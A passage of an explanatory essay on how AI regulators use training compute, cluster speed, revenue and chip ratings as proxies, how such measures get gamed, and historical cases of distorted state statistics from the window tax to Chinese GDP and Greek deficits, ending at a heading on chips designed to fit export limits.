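# Measuring compute and economic capacity for AI governance, and how the measures can be gamed

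## What is being measured, and why measures change behaviour

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) use numbers to help decide which developers, models, chips and data centres to oversee. The best-known number is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Others are the processing power of a data centre, a company's revenue and a model's score on a test. Each is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something nobody can measure, such as the risk that a model will help an attacker break into a power grid. Once a legal duty depends on a proxy, the companies being measured have a reason to care about the result, and the proxy may become a less accurate guide to what it stands for. Social scientists described this problem in the 1970s.

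### Training, inference and two units

The models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed pattern. In training, a computer repeatedly exposes the model to data and adjusts the parameters to improve its outputs. Inference means running the trained model to answer someone's question. Both use specialised chips, which developers own or rent by the thousand in data centres that provide power, cooling and fast connections between them.

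Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The total calculation a job took is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip or data centre in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) connects the two with a short calculation. Nvidia's A100 chip has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s in a number format common in training, so one A100 running at that speed for a week (604,800 seconds) performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, a total that would take about 53,000 of these chips a week to reach. No real workload keeps a chip at its peak. At an illustrative utilisation (the share of peak speed that a workload achieves) of 40 per cent, the same total takes about 13,000 chips ten weeks.

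A limit on a cluster's speed and a limit on a training run's total operations catch different things. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, no longer in force, had both. It set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training runs, and it also covered cloud providers hosting clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second with fast networking, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes. A cluster of exactly that speed could complete 10^26 operations in under twelve days at peak. A cluster one tenth as fast would fall outside the speed rule but could complete the same number of operations in about four months. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them give figures, and these would prohibit training runs above totals ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Two of the four would also prohibit clusters above 10^19 or 10^20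 FLOP/s. The thousandfold spread in the totals reflects different ambitions and different guesses about where danger begins.

A total in FLOP describes the training of one model, while computing power held describes a company, a country or a building. Analysts often state computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same power. This measure doesn't show how the hardware is used. Heim and Koessler note that the US order's cluster rule concerned the mere possession of infrastructure, which can serve inference as well as training. Regulators have used economic size for longer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites American labour law, which exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping, and US banking rules, which impose heightened supervision on banks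 with at least $250 billion in assets. Tested capability is how well a finished model performs on a set of tasks. The largest developers have based their own safety frameworks on it, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes, while regulators have relied on training compute.

These quantities often diverge. A company can own an enormous data centre but rent out every chip and train no models itself, while a small laboratory can rent the same chips for ten weeks and produce a model far out of proportion to its revenue.

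### From a risk to a legal duty

Heim and Koessler break the policymaker's task into five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric corresponds to those models, at what value of the metric the risk begins, and what to require above that value. Putting the answers into practice also takes a counting rule that settles what counts towards the metric and a report from somebody who knows the inputs. The full sequence is then risk, proxy metric, counting rule, report, threshold and requirement. Bommasani and colleagues describe a threshold as a simple decision rule under which a quantity is compared with a set value and whoever exceeds it gets more scrutiny.

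Error can enter at every link. Take an invented developer whose main training run used 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European line.

Training compute is already an imperfect proxy for risk. Compute correlates with a model's loss (its error at predicting data), loss with capability, and capability with risk, but Heim and Koessler consider none of these correlations perfect. The imperfections compound, so if each correlation were 0.8 and the errors were independent, compute and risk would correlate at only about 0.5. Work done after the main training run weakens the connection further, because it can improve a model by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite. If the factor were ten, the developer's model would perform like one trained on roughly 10^26 FLOP.

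The total also depends on the counting rule. The EU AI Act uses a cumulative total, which adds synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) to the main run. In the models that Heim and Koessler had data on in 2024, fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as the main run, and about 14 per cent in the largest case apart from one small robotics model. Adding 1 per cent brings the developer's total to 9.6 × 10^24, below the threshold, while adding 14 per cent brings it to 1.08 × 10^25, above it. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, partly because other companies go on fine-tuning the same model many times, and under their rule the developer stays below the threshold in either case. They also found no standard method of measurement, and thought the details hardly mattered while training compute was growing fourfold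 a year. That is a fair point about where to set a threshold, but the details still matter to a developer 5 per cent below one.

Suppose the true cumulative total is 1.08 × 10^25. The engineer who prepares the report calculates the total from hardware records, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation. If she enters a utilisation of 36 per cent instead of the correct 40, the total comes to 9.7 × 10^24 and the duty no longer applies. An outsider would struggle to notice the error. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the three jurisdictions it examines all rely on figures that developers report themselves, and none has an independent technical means of checking them.

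The threshold can also be in the wrong place. Nothing about a model changes abruptly at 10^25 FLOP, and a fixed value quickly becomes outdated when the training compute of leading systems doubles about every six months. Even a well-placed threshold may trigger a duty that doesn't address the harm. If an employer uses a model to sort job applicants and it discriminates, testing for large-scale societal risk is the wrong remedy, and Heim and Koessler would instead regulate that use of the model. More generally, they advise attaching light, provisional duties, such as notification and further testing, to crude proxies and reserving more burdensome duties for better measures. This limits the damage when the figure is wrong and reduces the benefit of manipulating it.

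### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the first reference to Goodhart's law to a paper that the British economist Charles Goodhart gave at its Sydney conference in July 1975. The paper, reprinted as Goodhart (1984) in *Problems of Monetary Management*, dealt with Britain's troubles with a new system of monetary control after 1971. Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

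Goodhart later explained the background to his remark in an account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each tended to pick the measure of money that had so far shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart called his remark a "humorous, throwaway line" resting on limited observation. Some of the pattern can be explained without any change in behaviour, because the steadiest of several series is steady partly by chance and will tend to be less steady later. Still, *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, cites later work by Andersen across several developed economies, which found that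 the targeted measure behaved differently from the others in each country. The paper treats this as a sign that people respond to targeting.

The popular wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 article by Marilyn Strathern. It fits compute thresholds rather poorly, because 10^25 FLOP is not a target that regulators want anyone to reach. It also omits Goodhart's point that authorities like to show that they are meeting the targets they set, and may ignore manipulation when they notice it.

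Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, had reached the same idea slightly earlier. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976; reprinted as Campbell, 2011), which he first presented in an earlier version in Hungary in May 1974, describes two laws. The first is that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure on people to corrupt the indicator. The second is that its use will then tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes" the indicator was meant to track. For example, when teachers drill pupils in the answers to a particular test, the scores lose their meaning and the teaching gets worse.

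Campbell gave the example of Chicago, where people trusted the census but distrusted the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any. He thought they were right, because jobs and money had always depended on votes, whereas until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions. Likewise, the reliability of training totals that laboratories published when no duty depended on them is weak evidence that totals will be as reliable now that duties do. Campbell described his evidence as mostly anecdotal, and he named indicators that seemed relatively immune, including the American cost-of-living index. Both laws describe a tendency, and judging how strong it is for a given figure requires evidence about that figure.

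### Four mechanisms, applied to compute

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the slogan combines. In its model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and selects whatever scores above a cut-off. A compute threshold has this form, with capability or risk as G and FLOP as M, except that selection brings scrutiny instead of approval.

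Regressional Goodhart requires only random error in the measure. If M equals G plus random error, the cases with the highest M will tend to have high G and also a large error in their favour. Where G and the error are independent and normally distributed, the expected excess of G over its average equals the excess of M over its average multiplied by var(G) / (var(G) + var(error)). With equal variances, a regulator should therefore expect G to be only half as far above its average as M is. Some models above 10^25 FLOP will have used that much compute because of poor data or inefficient methods, and they will be less capable than their totals suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest variant to overcome, since anyone who knows the size of the error can discount for it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the effect stays weak with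 normally distributed error, but that if extreme errors are common enough (a power-law tail thicker than the goal's own), M and G become negatively correlated among the top values. For compute, that would mean the very largest runs yield worse models than slightly smaller ones. This is unlikely because Heim and Koessler put the chip rental for a 10^26 FLOP run at about $70 million, and few companies waste that much money for long.

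In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the old relationship between a measure and its target no longer holds. This can happen when a simple curve has been fitted to a limited range. The scaling laws relating compute to loss describe past models, but a threshold singles out the largest new ones, where the curve has the least data behind it. It can also happen when a different process takes over. A model that does a lot of computation for each answer gets part of its capability from inference, which the training total doesn't count. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that all the threshold regimes it reviews attach duties to training compute and none to inference.

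In the causal variant, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and what it tracks. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who sites windmills using a model of wind speed and forgets that the windmills will slow the wind. A government might likewise notice that countries with many H100-equivalents also have strong AI industries, and buy 50,000 chips. Its figure for computing power jumps. If the country lacked engineers or electricity, the chips stand idle, and the figure no longer tracks the strength of its AI industry.

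Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims, and Manheim and Garrabrant classify Campbell's law under it. A developer that wants to avoid European duties could stop its main training run early and recover the lost capability by some method that the counting rule omits. How serious this is depends on how hard it is to change the metric without changing the capability it is meant to track. Heim and Koessler think this is hard for compute, because using less of it with a given architecture and algorithm produces a less capable model, whereas a developer could easily lower a test score. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* in effect replies that developers can change their methods, and lists distillation (training a model on the outputs of another, usually larger, one) among the ways around the measure. These views can both be right, because compute is hard to fake while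 a developer's methods stay fixed but becomes easier to fake as alternative methods improve.

### Error, choice, conduct and falsehood

Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme explains why a proxy and its goal diverge. An inspector looking at a suspicious figure has the more practical problem of working out what the company did. There are four possibilities, and Campbell gives an example of each.

A measure can mislead through honest error. The American census missed many young Black men, though nobody gained from the omission, and an engineer who enters the wrong utilisation figure makes the same kind of mistake. Choosing the most favourable of several permitted methods is different, but it is harder to condemn than lying. American police forces under pressure to show falling crime recorded offences in less serious classes. Officers were making a permitted choice when the rules gave them discretion,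 but they were lying when the facts plainly fitted a more serious class. A developer allowed to estimate its compute from either the model's specifications or hardware records can calculate both and submit the lower figure.

When people respond to a measure by changing what they do, the figure they report can still be accurate. Soviet nail factories whose production targets were set by weight made their heaviest nails and reported the true weight. Similarly, a developer may end a training run at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and report exactly that. False reporting changes only the record, as when police officers did not write down complaints they had little hope of solving, or when a developer leaves a fine-tuning run out of its total.

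Honest error, choice within the counting rules, changed conduct and false reporting call for different remedies. Better instruments reduce honest error, and a tighter counting rule removes the room for choice. Audits and penalties address false reports, but they do nothing about a true figure that results from changed conduct. To address that, the regulator would have to change the proxy or the threshold. The four also produce different patterns in the data. Random errors fall on both sides of a threshold. The other three all push figures in the same direction and can produce bunching, an excess of cases just below the threshold, but bunching alone cannot show which of the three caused it.

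A developer games a measure when it escapes a consequence without changing the thing the measure stands for. Not every change in behaviour does this. A developer that responds to the threshold by training a smaller, less capable and less dangerous model has done roughly what the legislator hoped. It has gamed the measure if it still reaches the same capability using methods that the measure does not count. The reported total may be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence about the model itself.

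## State statistics before AI, and how they were distorted

Telling a real change from an evasion was difficult long before computers existed. Governments have based taxes, promotions and food deliveries on reported numbers for centuries, and in some cases later investigators could reconstruct the true figures and compare them with the reported ones.

### Why states count

Rulers first counted people and property to collect taxes and raise armies. William I's commissioners compiled Domesday Book in 1086 to record who held land in England and what it was worth. From 1733, each Prussian regiment kept a roll of the young men in its recruiting district. A king could learn from such lists what one manor or village owed him, but not how much the whole country could pay.

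William Petty, an English physician who had surveyed confiscated land in Ireland for Cromwell's government, tried to estimate England's total income. He wrote *Verbum Sapienti* in 1665, during a war with the Dutch, to show how the king could raise more money. He supposed that 6 million people each spent about £6 13s 4d a year, for a total of £40 million. He estimated the yearly income from land, houses, ships and other property at £15 million, attributed the other £25 million to labour, and concluded that taxes should fall on labour as well as on land. Petty later called his method political arithmetic and promised to argue only in terms of "number, weight, or measure". But he got the £25 million by subtracting one guess from another, not from wage records, and assuming 5 million people instead of 6 would have reduced it to about £18 million.

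In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott calls a society legible if officials can understand it from a distance. Villagers might know which family could graze which meadow in which month, but a tax office in the capital couldn't use that knowledge. States therefore imposed permanent surnames, standard weights and maps that gave each plot a single owner. Scott's main claim is that these simplifications change what they describe. German foresters who thought of a forest as a volume of timber replaced mixed woodland with rows of spruce. The first crop did very well, but later ones did much worse because the soil had deteriorated.

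The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials also like numbers because applying a numerical rule makes them appear impartial, which matters most to those whose authority is weak. The US Army Corps of Engineers developed its cost-benefit calculations largely to defend its dams and canals against rival agencies and suspicious congressmen. French state engineers had more secure positions and could rely more openly on their own judgement. If Porter is right, an agency may keep using a number it knows to be poor because the number protects it from criticism.

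Modern national accounts were developed during the Great Depression and the Second World War. In 1932 the US Senate asked the Department of Commerce to estimate national income. The economist Simon Kuznets, who led the work, reported in 1934 that it had fallen by about half since 1929. He warned against inferring the nation's welfare from the total. During the war, governments needed to know how much an economy could produce for the army while still feeding civilians. Kuznets, by then at the War Production Board, helped show that the American military had ordered more than industry could make. War planners needed military spending to be counted as output, and the accounts that governments adopted count it that way. Kuznets thought it was mostly a cost of protecting income and shouldn't count as income itself.

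### Four distorted figures

Parliament imposed the window tax in 1696 and repealed it in 1851. The number of windows served as a measure of wealth, and an assessor could count them from the street, whereas the earlier hearth tax had required him to enter the house. Householders could lower their tax by having fewer windows. From 1747, a house with 10 to 14 windows paid sixpence per window and one with 15 to 19 paid ninepence per window, so a fifteenth window raised the bill from 7 shillings to 11 shillings and 3 pence. In *The Window Tax*, Oates and Schwab (2015) used window counts for individual houses from microfilmed local tax records and found strong evidence of avoidance, with houses clustered at 9, 14 and 19 windows.

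An assessor could count windows accurately, but the count became a worse guide to wealth as people altered their houses to reduce the tax. The tax also left poorer people in rooms with few windows or none, according to Conversable Economist's *The Window Tax* (2015). These effects were obvious at the time, but the tax lasted for 54 years after William Pitt tripled the rates in 1797. The day after that increase, people blocked up thousands of windows and chalked on them "Lighten our darkness we beseech thee, O Pitt!", according to the Lincoln Institute's history, *The Window Tax*.

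Soviet planners depended on factories to report their own output. A manager earned a bonus for fulfilling the annual plan but usually got none for reaching 99 per cent of it. For *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), Joseph Berliner interviewed émigrés who had worked in Soviet industry. They described managers who concealed capacity from the ministry to get an easier target, then avoided beating it by much because the ministry would raise the next one. The same managers might also exaggerate their output. Ministries had little reason to check the reports closely, since their own superiors judged them by the same totals.

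Some of the figures were invented. Officials in Soviet Uzbekistan reported cotton that nobody had grown, and Moscow paid for it until investigators exposed the scheme in the 1980s. Much of the remaining distortion came from prices. A factory could replace an old product with a slightly altered, more expensive one, and the official index would record part of the price increase as growth. In 1987 the economists Grigorii Khanin and Vasilii Seliunin recalculated Soviet growth using measures that depended less on reported prices. The official series showed national income growing about ninetyfold between 1928 and 1985, while they estimated six- to sevenfold growth. Their method was rough, and American intelligence estimates lay between the two figures, but the gap is too large for any plausible correction to close.

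During China's Great Leap Forward, local party leaders reported the grain harvest. Announcing record crops showed loyalty to Mao Zedong's plan, and those who doubted it risked punishment. Each level of government inflated the totals it received, and the national claim for 1958 reached 375 million tonnes. Later official statistics put the harvest at about 200 million. The state collected grain based on the inflated figures, taking about 40 per cent of a much smaller harvest in 1959, compared with about a quarter of the harvest in 1957. When collectors couldn't find the grain, many officials concluded that peasants were hiding it, rather than that the figures were wrong, and searched their homes.

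The economist Wei Xiong describes the consequences in a comment published with *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019). The central government sent no relief for the first two years of the 1959–61 famine and went on exporting grain, some of it as food aid to Africa. Xiong cites strong evidence from Meng, Qian and Yared that excessive procurement made the famine worse. He is more tentative about how far the false reports caused the procurement, and about whether they also encouraged Beijing to move farm workers into industry as the harvest was collapsing.

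Greece understated its budget deficit, which European rules limited to 3 per cent of GDP. The national statistical service was part of the finance ministry, so the government controlled the people who calculated its deficit. A low figure helped Greece to join the euro in 2001 and to avoid sanctions afterwards. In 2004 Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, revised the deficit for 1999, the year used to judge Greece's admission, from 1.8 to 3.4 per cent of GDP. The Greek accounts had left out some military purchases and overstated the surpluses of social security funds. Greek debt had grown faster than the reported deficits could explain, which was a clue that the government was borrowing to cover larger ones.

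The larger scandal came in October 2009, when a newly elected Greek government raised the estimated deficit for that year from 3.7 to 12.5 per cent of GDP. Eurostat eventually accepted a figure above 15. Some of the gap arose because 3.7 per cent was a forecast and the recession had cut tax receipts. The revision for 2008, from 5.0 to 7.7 per cent, is better evidence of falsification because that year had already ended. A European Commission report of January 2010 found deliberate misreporting as well as poor methods.

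### Comparing reported growth with light from space

These cases came to light because somebody could eventually compare the figure with another source. For almost every country, one such source is now satellite measurements of light at night. Places become brighter as their economies grow, and a finance ministry can't easily alter what a satellite records.

*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares reported GDP with night-time light to look for exaggeration by authoritarian governments. It covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and measures political freedom with an index from the American organisation Freedom House. The paper estimates the elasticity of GDP with respect to light, which is the percentage rise in reported GDP that accompanies a 1 per cent rise in light. Suppose reported growth is β times the growth in light in democracies and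 β(1 + σ) times in autocracies. If light responds to real growth in the same way everywhere and democracies report honestly, σ is the proportion by which autocracies exaggerate growth. In an invented example, if a 10 per cent rise in light accompanied a rise in reported GDP of 3 per cent in democracies and just over 4 per cent in autocracies, σ would be about 0.35.

Martinez's main estimate is that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35 per cent. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study gives the example of true growth of 2 per cent being reported as 2.7 per cent. Correcting for the overstatement raises the number of democracies among the 20 fastest-growing countries in the study period from five to ten.

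Autocracies might report more GDP growth for the same extra light without anybody lying, if their growth typically comes from industries that emit little light. Martinez controlled for many such differences between economies, and the gap remained. The gap's timing is harder to explain by the mix of industries, which doesn't usually change because an election is coming. An earlier draft by Martinez reports that the gap widens in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country becomes too rich for certain foreign aid. A government still eligible for that aid has a reason not to report too high an income. *Measuring Quarterly Economic Growth from Outer Space*, which estimated the relationship in the other direction, found that a 1 per cent change in GDP goes with a 1.55 per cent change in light in emerging and developing economies. That number varied only somewhat with a country's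 income and economic structure. This also counts against the industry explanation, although the paper didn't compare political regimes.

The assumption that democracies report honestly is weaker. A working paper by Ho Fai Chan and others applied the night-light method to democracies and found that governments gained in the polls after over-reporting growth. An overstatement of about 1 per cent was associated with a rise of about 0.5 per cent in voters' intention to support the government. If democracies exaggerate too, Martinez's estimate of 35 per cent measures only how much more autocracies exaggerate, and their full exaggeration is larger.

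The light data also have faults. Gibson, Alimi and Boe-Gibson (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, criticise economists for misunderstanding the older satellite series, which Martinez used. Its brightness scale stops at 63, and the sensor blurs light over an area far larger than the roughly 1 square kilometre cells of the data researchers receive. Blurring matters less for a national average than for a village. The ceiling could matter, because a city centre already at 63 can grow without appearing brighter. If this happened more in autocracies, their growth would look exaggerated.

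Poor but honest measurement can also make official GDP differ from satellite estimates. *Dynamics and Spatial Distribution of Global Nighttime Lights* (2013) gives the example of Burundi, whose official GDP shrank by 0.3 per cent a year between 1992 and 2006 while satellite data implied growth of 2.9 per cent. Burundi's government had no obvious reason to invent a decline. A difference between light and GDP in one country is therefore weak evidence about its government's honesty. The 35 per cent figure is an average and should not be applied to a particular country.

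Comparing reported GDP with night-time light is easier to defend within one country, because the cities share a political system and a statistical method. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) uses this comparison to measure GDP manipulation by Chinese cities. As a check, it ranks the cities each year by reported GDP and by light, then compares the rankings, so it doesn't have to assume an exact formula connecting the two. It also tests the main measure against documented cases of falsification.

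### Rebuilding China's growth from tax records

The Chinese case shows in more detail who alters the figures. Local statistical bureaus estimate GDP for their own area. They formally belong to the National Bureau of Statistics (NBS), but local governments pay their staff and decide who gets promoted. The NBS knows this and calculates national GDP separately. Chen and colleagues began by adding up the provinces' GDP figures. In the mid-1990s the sum was 4 to 6 per cent below the national figure. From 2003 the sum exceeded the national figure, and after 2006 the excess settled at about 5 per cent of GDP. The excess after 2003 came entirely from industry.

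This shows that the NBS corrects the provincial figures, but not whether it corrects them enough. To find out, Chen and colleagues used revenue from value-added tax, which is charged on the value each firm adds to what it buys. The rate on most industrial goods was 17 per cent. Until 2016 three-quarters of the revenue went to the central government, so a province that invented taxable output would have owed Beijing money. Computers had also checked firms' invoices against each other since 2005, which made evasion difficult. Industrial tax revenue rose from 10.4 per cent of reported industrial GDP in 2001 to 12.9 per cent in 2007, as enforcement improved, but had fallen to 9.3 per cent by 2016. The fall means that either tax collectors had begun to miss a good deal of output or much of the reported output didn't exist.

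Chen and colleagues assumed the second. They let industrial GDP grow only as fast as the tax revenue and subtracted the difference from national GDP:

Adjusted GDP = official GDP − (official industrial GDP − adjusted industrial GDP)

Between 2009 and 2016 the tax revenue grew about 3.4 percentage points a year more slowly than official industrial output. Industry was about a third of the economy, so lowering its growth to match the tax revenue reduces annual GDP growth from 2010 to 2016 by about 1.1 points. Applying the same correction to wholesale and retail trade brings the reduction to 1.5 points, and reducing construction in line with lower investment brings it to 1.8. With all three changes, average nominal growth falls from 11.5 to 9.65 per cent a year.

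They then tried a method that doesn't depend on the tax. They estimated how provincial industrial output had moved with electricity use, rail freight, foreign trade and other indicators between 2000 and 2007, when they thought exaggeration was milder, and used the relationship to predict output after 2008. This found less exaggeration. David Dollar, an economist who commented on the paper, compared the tax results with the version of the model that leaves out both light and tax data:

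| Period | Overstatement of annual growth, tax method (percentage points) | Overstatement, statistical model (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 3.3 | −0.4 |
| 2012–16 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 2010–16 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Almost all the disagreement comes from 2010 and 2011. Dollar suspects the tax data are misleading for those years because China had restored tax exemptions for some exporters after the financial crisis, so exports could recover without raising tax revenue. Chang-Tai Hsieh, one of the paper's authors, replied that they had used revenue before export rebates. This accounts for tax the state collected and then refunded, but not for tax it never collected because of the exemptions. Dollar regards an overstatement of about 1 percentage point a year as the robust result, and that seems the safer number to use.

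Xiong raised a different problem, which was that the supposedly reliable tax data were partly falsified too. Liaoning, Tianjin and Inner Mongolia later admitted overstating their tax revenue as well as their GDP. These admissions also need some caution, since they came from new leaders who could blame disgraced predecessors and ask Beijing for larger transfers. Liaoning's revised GDP was about 22 per cent below the previous year's official figure, and Inner Mongolia's about 11 per cent. Chen and colleagues had estimated overstatements of 9 and 15 per cent. Their tax method correctly identified two provinces that had falsified their accounts, but its estimates were well off, too low for Liaoning and too high for Inner Mongolia.

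Other independent measures do not all match the tax data. In the discussion of the paper, Jonathan Wright cited work by Hu and Yao using satellite data that found roughly twice as much misreporting. Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin also used night lights, but their 2017 paper was titled *China's GDP Growth May Be Understated*. Eswar Prasad thought official statistics might miss part of the fast-growing service sector, where value-added tax is harder to collect. Chen and colleagues accepted the official figures for most services because they had nothing better.

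### What made distortion harder

In China, the same local bureaus estimated consumption and investment, so comparing the two holds the reporter constant. Their consumption figures added up to almost exactly the national total, while by 2016 their investment figures exceeded it by about 13 per cent of GDP. The party rewarded officials for investment and growth, and nobody audited the project reports behind the investment figures. The consumption figures came from household surveys, and no official's career depended on them. To make the accounts balance, the bureaus entered the difference as goods arriving from elsewhere, a residual like Petty's £25 million. The timing also fits this explanation, since the party began to judge officials by local economic performance in the late 1990s and the provincial total overtook the national one a few years later. A developer near a compute threshold wants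 a low figure, and so resembles the English householder more than the Chinese official.

Governments can sometimes discourage inflated statistics by tying taxes or transfers to the reported figures. In a simplified version of Xiong's model, a province collects tax at rate *t* on its true output *Y* but sends Beijing a share *c* of its reported output *Y′*, so it keeps *tY* − *cY′*. With a true output of 100, a tax rate of 20 per cent and a transfer rate of 10 per cent, an honest province keeps 10. If it reports 110, it keeps 9. An ambitious leader may still over-report, judging that a promotion is worth the lost revenue. Some commentators suspect that fast-growing provinces such as Guangdong under-report to keep more tax. James Madison recommended a similar balance of incentives in *The Federalist* in 1788. The US Constitution used the census to allocate both seats in Congress and direct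 taxes, so a state that inflated its population to gain seats would also raise its tax bill.

A second measure is a useful check on a government's statistics when the government cannot control it. Martinez said in *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance* (Harris School of Public Policy, 2022) that autocracies avoid inflating foreign trade, which other countries also record, and mostly exaggerate public investment and government consumption. An invented export is easy to catch because the trading partner's customs office has no record of it. But a government can also suppress the second measure. Prasad recalled a senior Chinese official who doubted the numbers from the National Bureau of Statistics (NBS) and presented his own to the State Council, China's cabinet. Two weeks later, the NBS wrote to him that it was illegal for any other institution to collect GDP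 data.

The people who produce official figures can also come under political pressure. The Soviet census of 1937 counted far fewer people than Stalin had led the country to expect, and the state executed the officials in charge of it. Pressure is usually milder. China's National Bureau of Statistics (NBS) corrects provincial GDP but doesn't publish its correction for each province, perhaps because provincial party leaders outrank its director. From 2012 firms entered their data directly into a central online system, bypassing local statistics bureaus, but local governments still found ways to influence what firms entered. The NBS may also be reluctant to publish a growth figure far below the target that the premier announces in advance.

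Greece created an independent statistical authority in 2010, and its first head, Andreas Georgiou, produced deficit figures that Eurostat accepted without reservation. Greek prosecutors nevertheless pursued him for years over accusations that he had inflated the 2009 deficit. In 2017 a court convicted him of breach of duty for sending the figures to Eurostat without first putting them to a vote of the authority's board, and gave him a suspended sentence.

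## Rating chips and data centres for export control

A computer's peak speed is easier to check than a budget deficit, because it follows from the computer's design and customers would notice if the manufacturer exaggerated it. The United States used such ratings to control exports long before anyone regulated AI. False speed figures have caused few problems, but ordinary computers became fast enough to exceed the limits, manufacturers designed products to stay within them, and customers found ways to use fast chips without importing them.

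### From MTOPS to weighted teraflops

During the Cold War the United States and its allies kept fast computers from the Soviet bloc, chiefly because engineers could use them to design nuclear weapons and break codes. In the early 1990s they adopted a measure called composite theoretical performance (CTP), stated in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An exporter took the highest rate at which a processor could perform operations and multiplied it by a factor L, which depended on the number of bits in each operation:

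L = 1/3 + (number of bits / 96)

A 64-bit operation counted in full, a 32-bit operation as two-thirds and a 16-bit operation as half. If several processors shared one memory, the exporter took the rating of the fastest and added 75 per cent of the rating of each of the others. A machine with four processors of 1,000 MTOPS each was therefore rated at 3,250 MTOPS.

In 1991 the US government treated any computer above 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) as a supercomputer. Chips improved so fast that the government had to keep raising its limits. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before shipping a machine above 2,000 MTOPS to countries such as China, Russia and India. Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer released in 1999, exceeded that limit. By January 2002 the notification limit had reached 190,000 MTOPS. Increases took effect late because Congress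 had given itself 180 days to review each one.

Higher limits dealt with faster desktops but not with clusters. From the mid-1990s, engineers joined ordinary personal computers with standard network equipment and ran them as a single machine. CTP rated each computer separately, and each was well below the limit, so a foreign laboratory could buy many of them freely and connect them later. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, judged the controls ineffective for this reason.

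In April 2006 the United States replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), measured in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second. An exporter added up the following product for every processor in the system:

APP = sum of (operations per clock cycle × clock frequency × weight)

Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), measured in weighted teraflops (WT), counted only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. It weighted them by 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and by 0.3 for any other kind. The weights were in effect a fixed allowance for utilisation, because vector supercomputers could fetch data fast enough to keep working through a large physics simulation, whereas ordinary processors spent much of their time waiting for data. The original limit of 0.75 WT allowed a peak of 2.5 trillion operations per second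 from ordinary processors but only 0.83 trillion from vector ones. A PowerPC 750 processor running at 800 million cycles a second, with one operation per cycle, had an APP of 0.00024 WT, so it took 3,125 of them to reach the limit.

Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) counts only operations at 64-bit precision or higher. That suited simulations that need such precision, including those of nuclear weapons. Governments concerned about AI needed a different rating, because neural networks train well with 16 bits or fewer. Nvidia's H100 chip, for example, has a peak speed of about 67 trillion operations per second at 64 bits and about 989 trillion at 16 bits, but its APP rating excludes the 16-bit figure.

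### Total processing performance

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, introduced limits for AI chips in October 2022. Its rating has since acquired the name total processing performance (TPP). The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) defines TPP as twice a chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, times the bit length of the operation. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it consists of two arithmetic steps. With speeds in trillions of steps per second, the formula becomes:

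TPP = peak operations per second × bit length

An H100 can do 989.5 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. At 8 bits it can do 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 is also 15,832. The speed doubles when the bit length halves, so a manufacturer can't change the rating by choosing which speed to advertise. CTP gave a 16-bit operation half the weight of a 64-bit one, and TPP gives it a quarter.

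The bit-length rule makes it harder to compare a limit in TPP with a threshold in FLOP. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can perform up to twice as many operations on the same chips, which raises the training total but leaves the chips' TPP unchanged. TPP is also based on the chip's peak speed and leaves out how fast the chip can read its memory or exchange data with other chips. These omissions, and BIS's attempts to correct them, shaped Nvidia's products for China.

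### Chips designed to fit the limits

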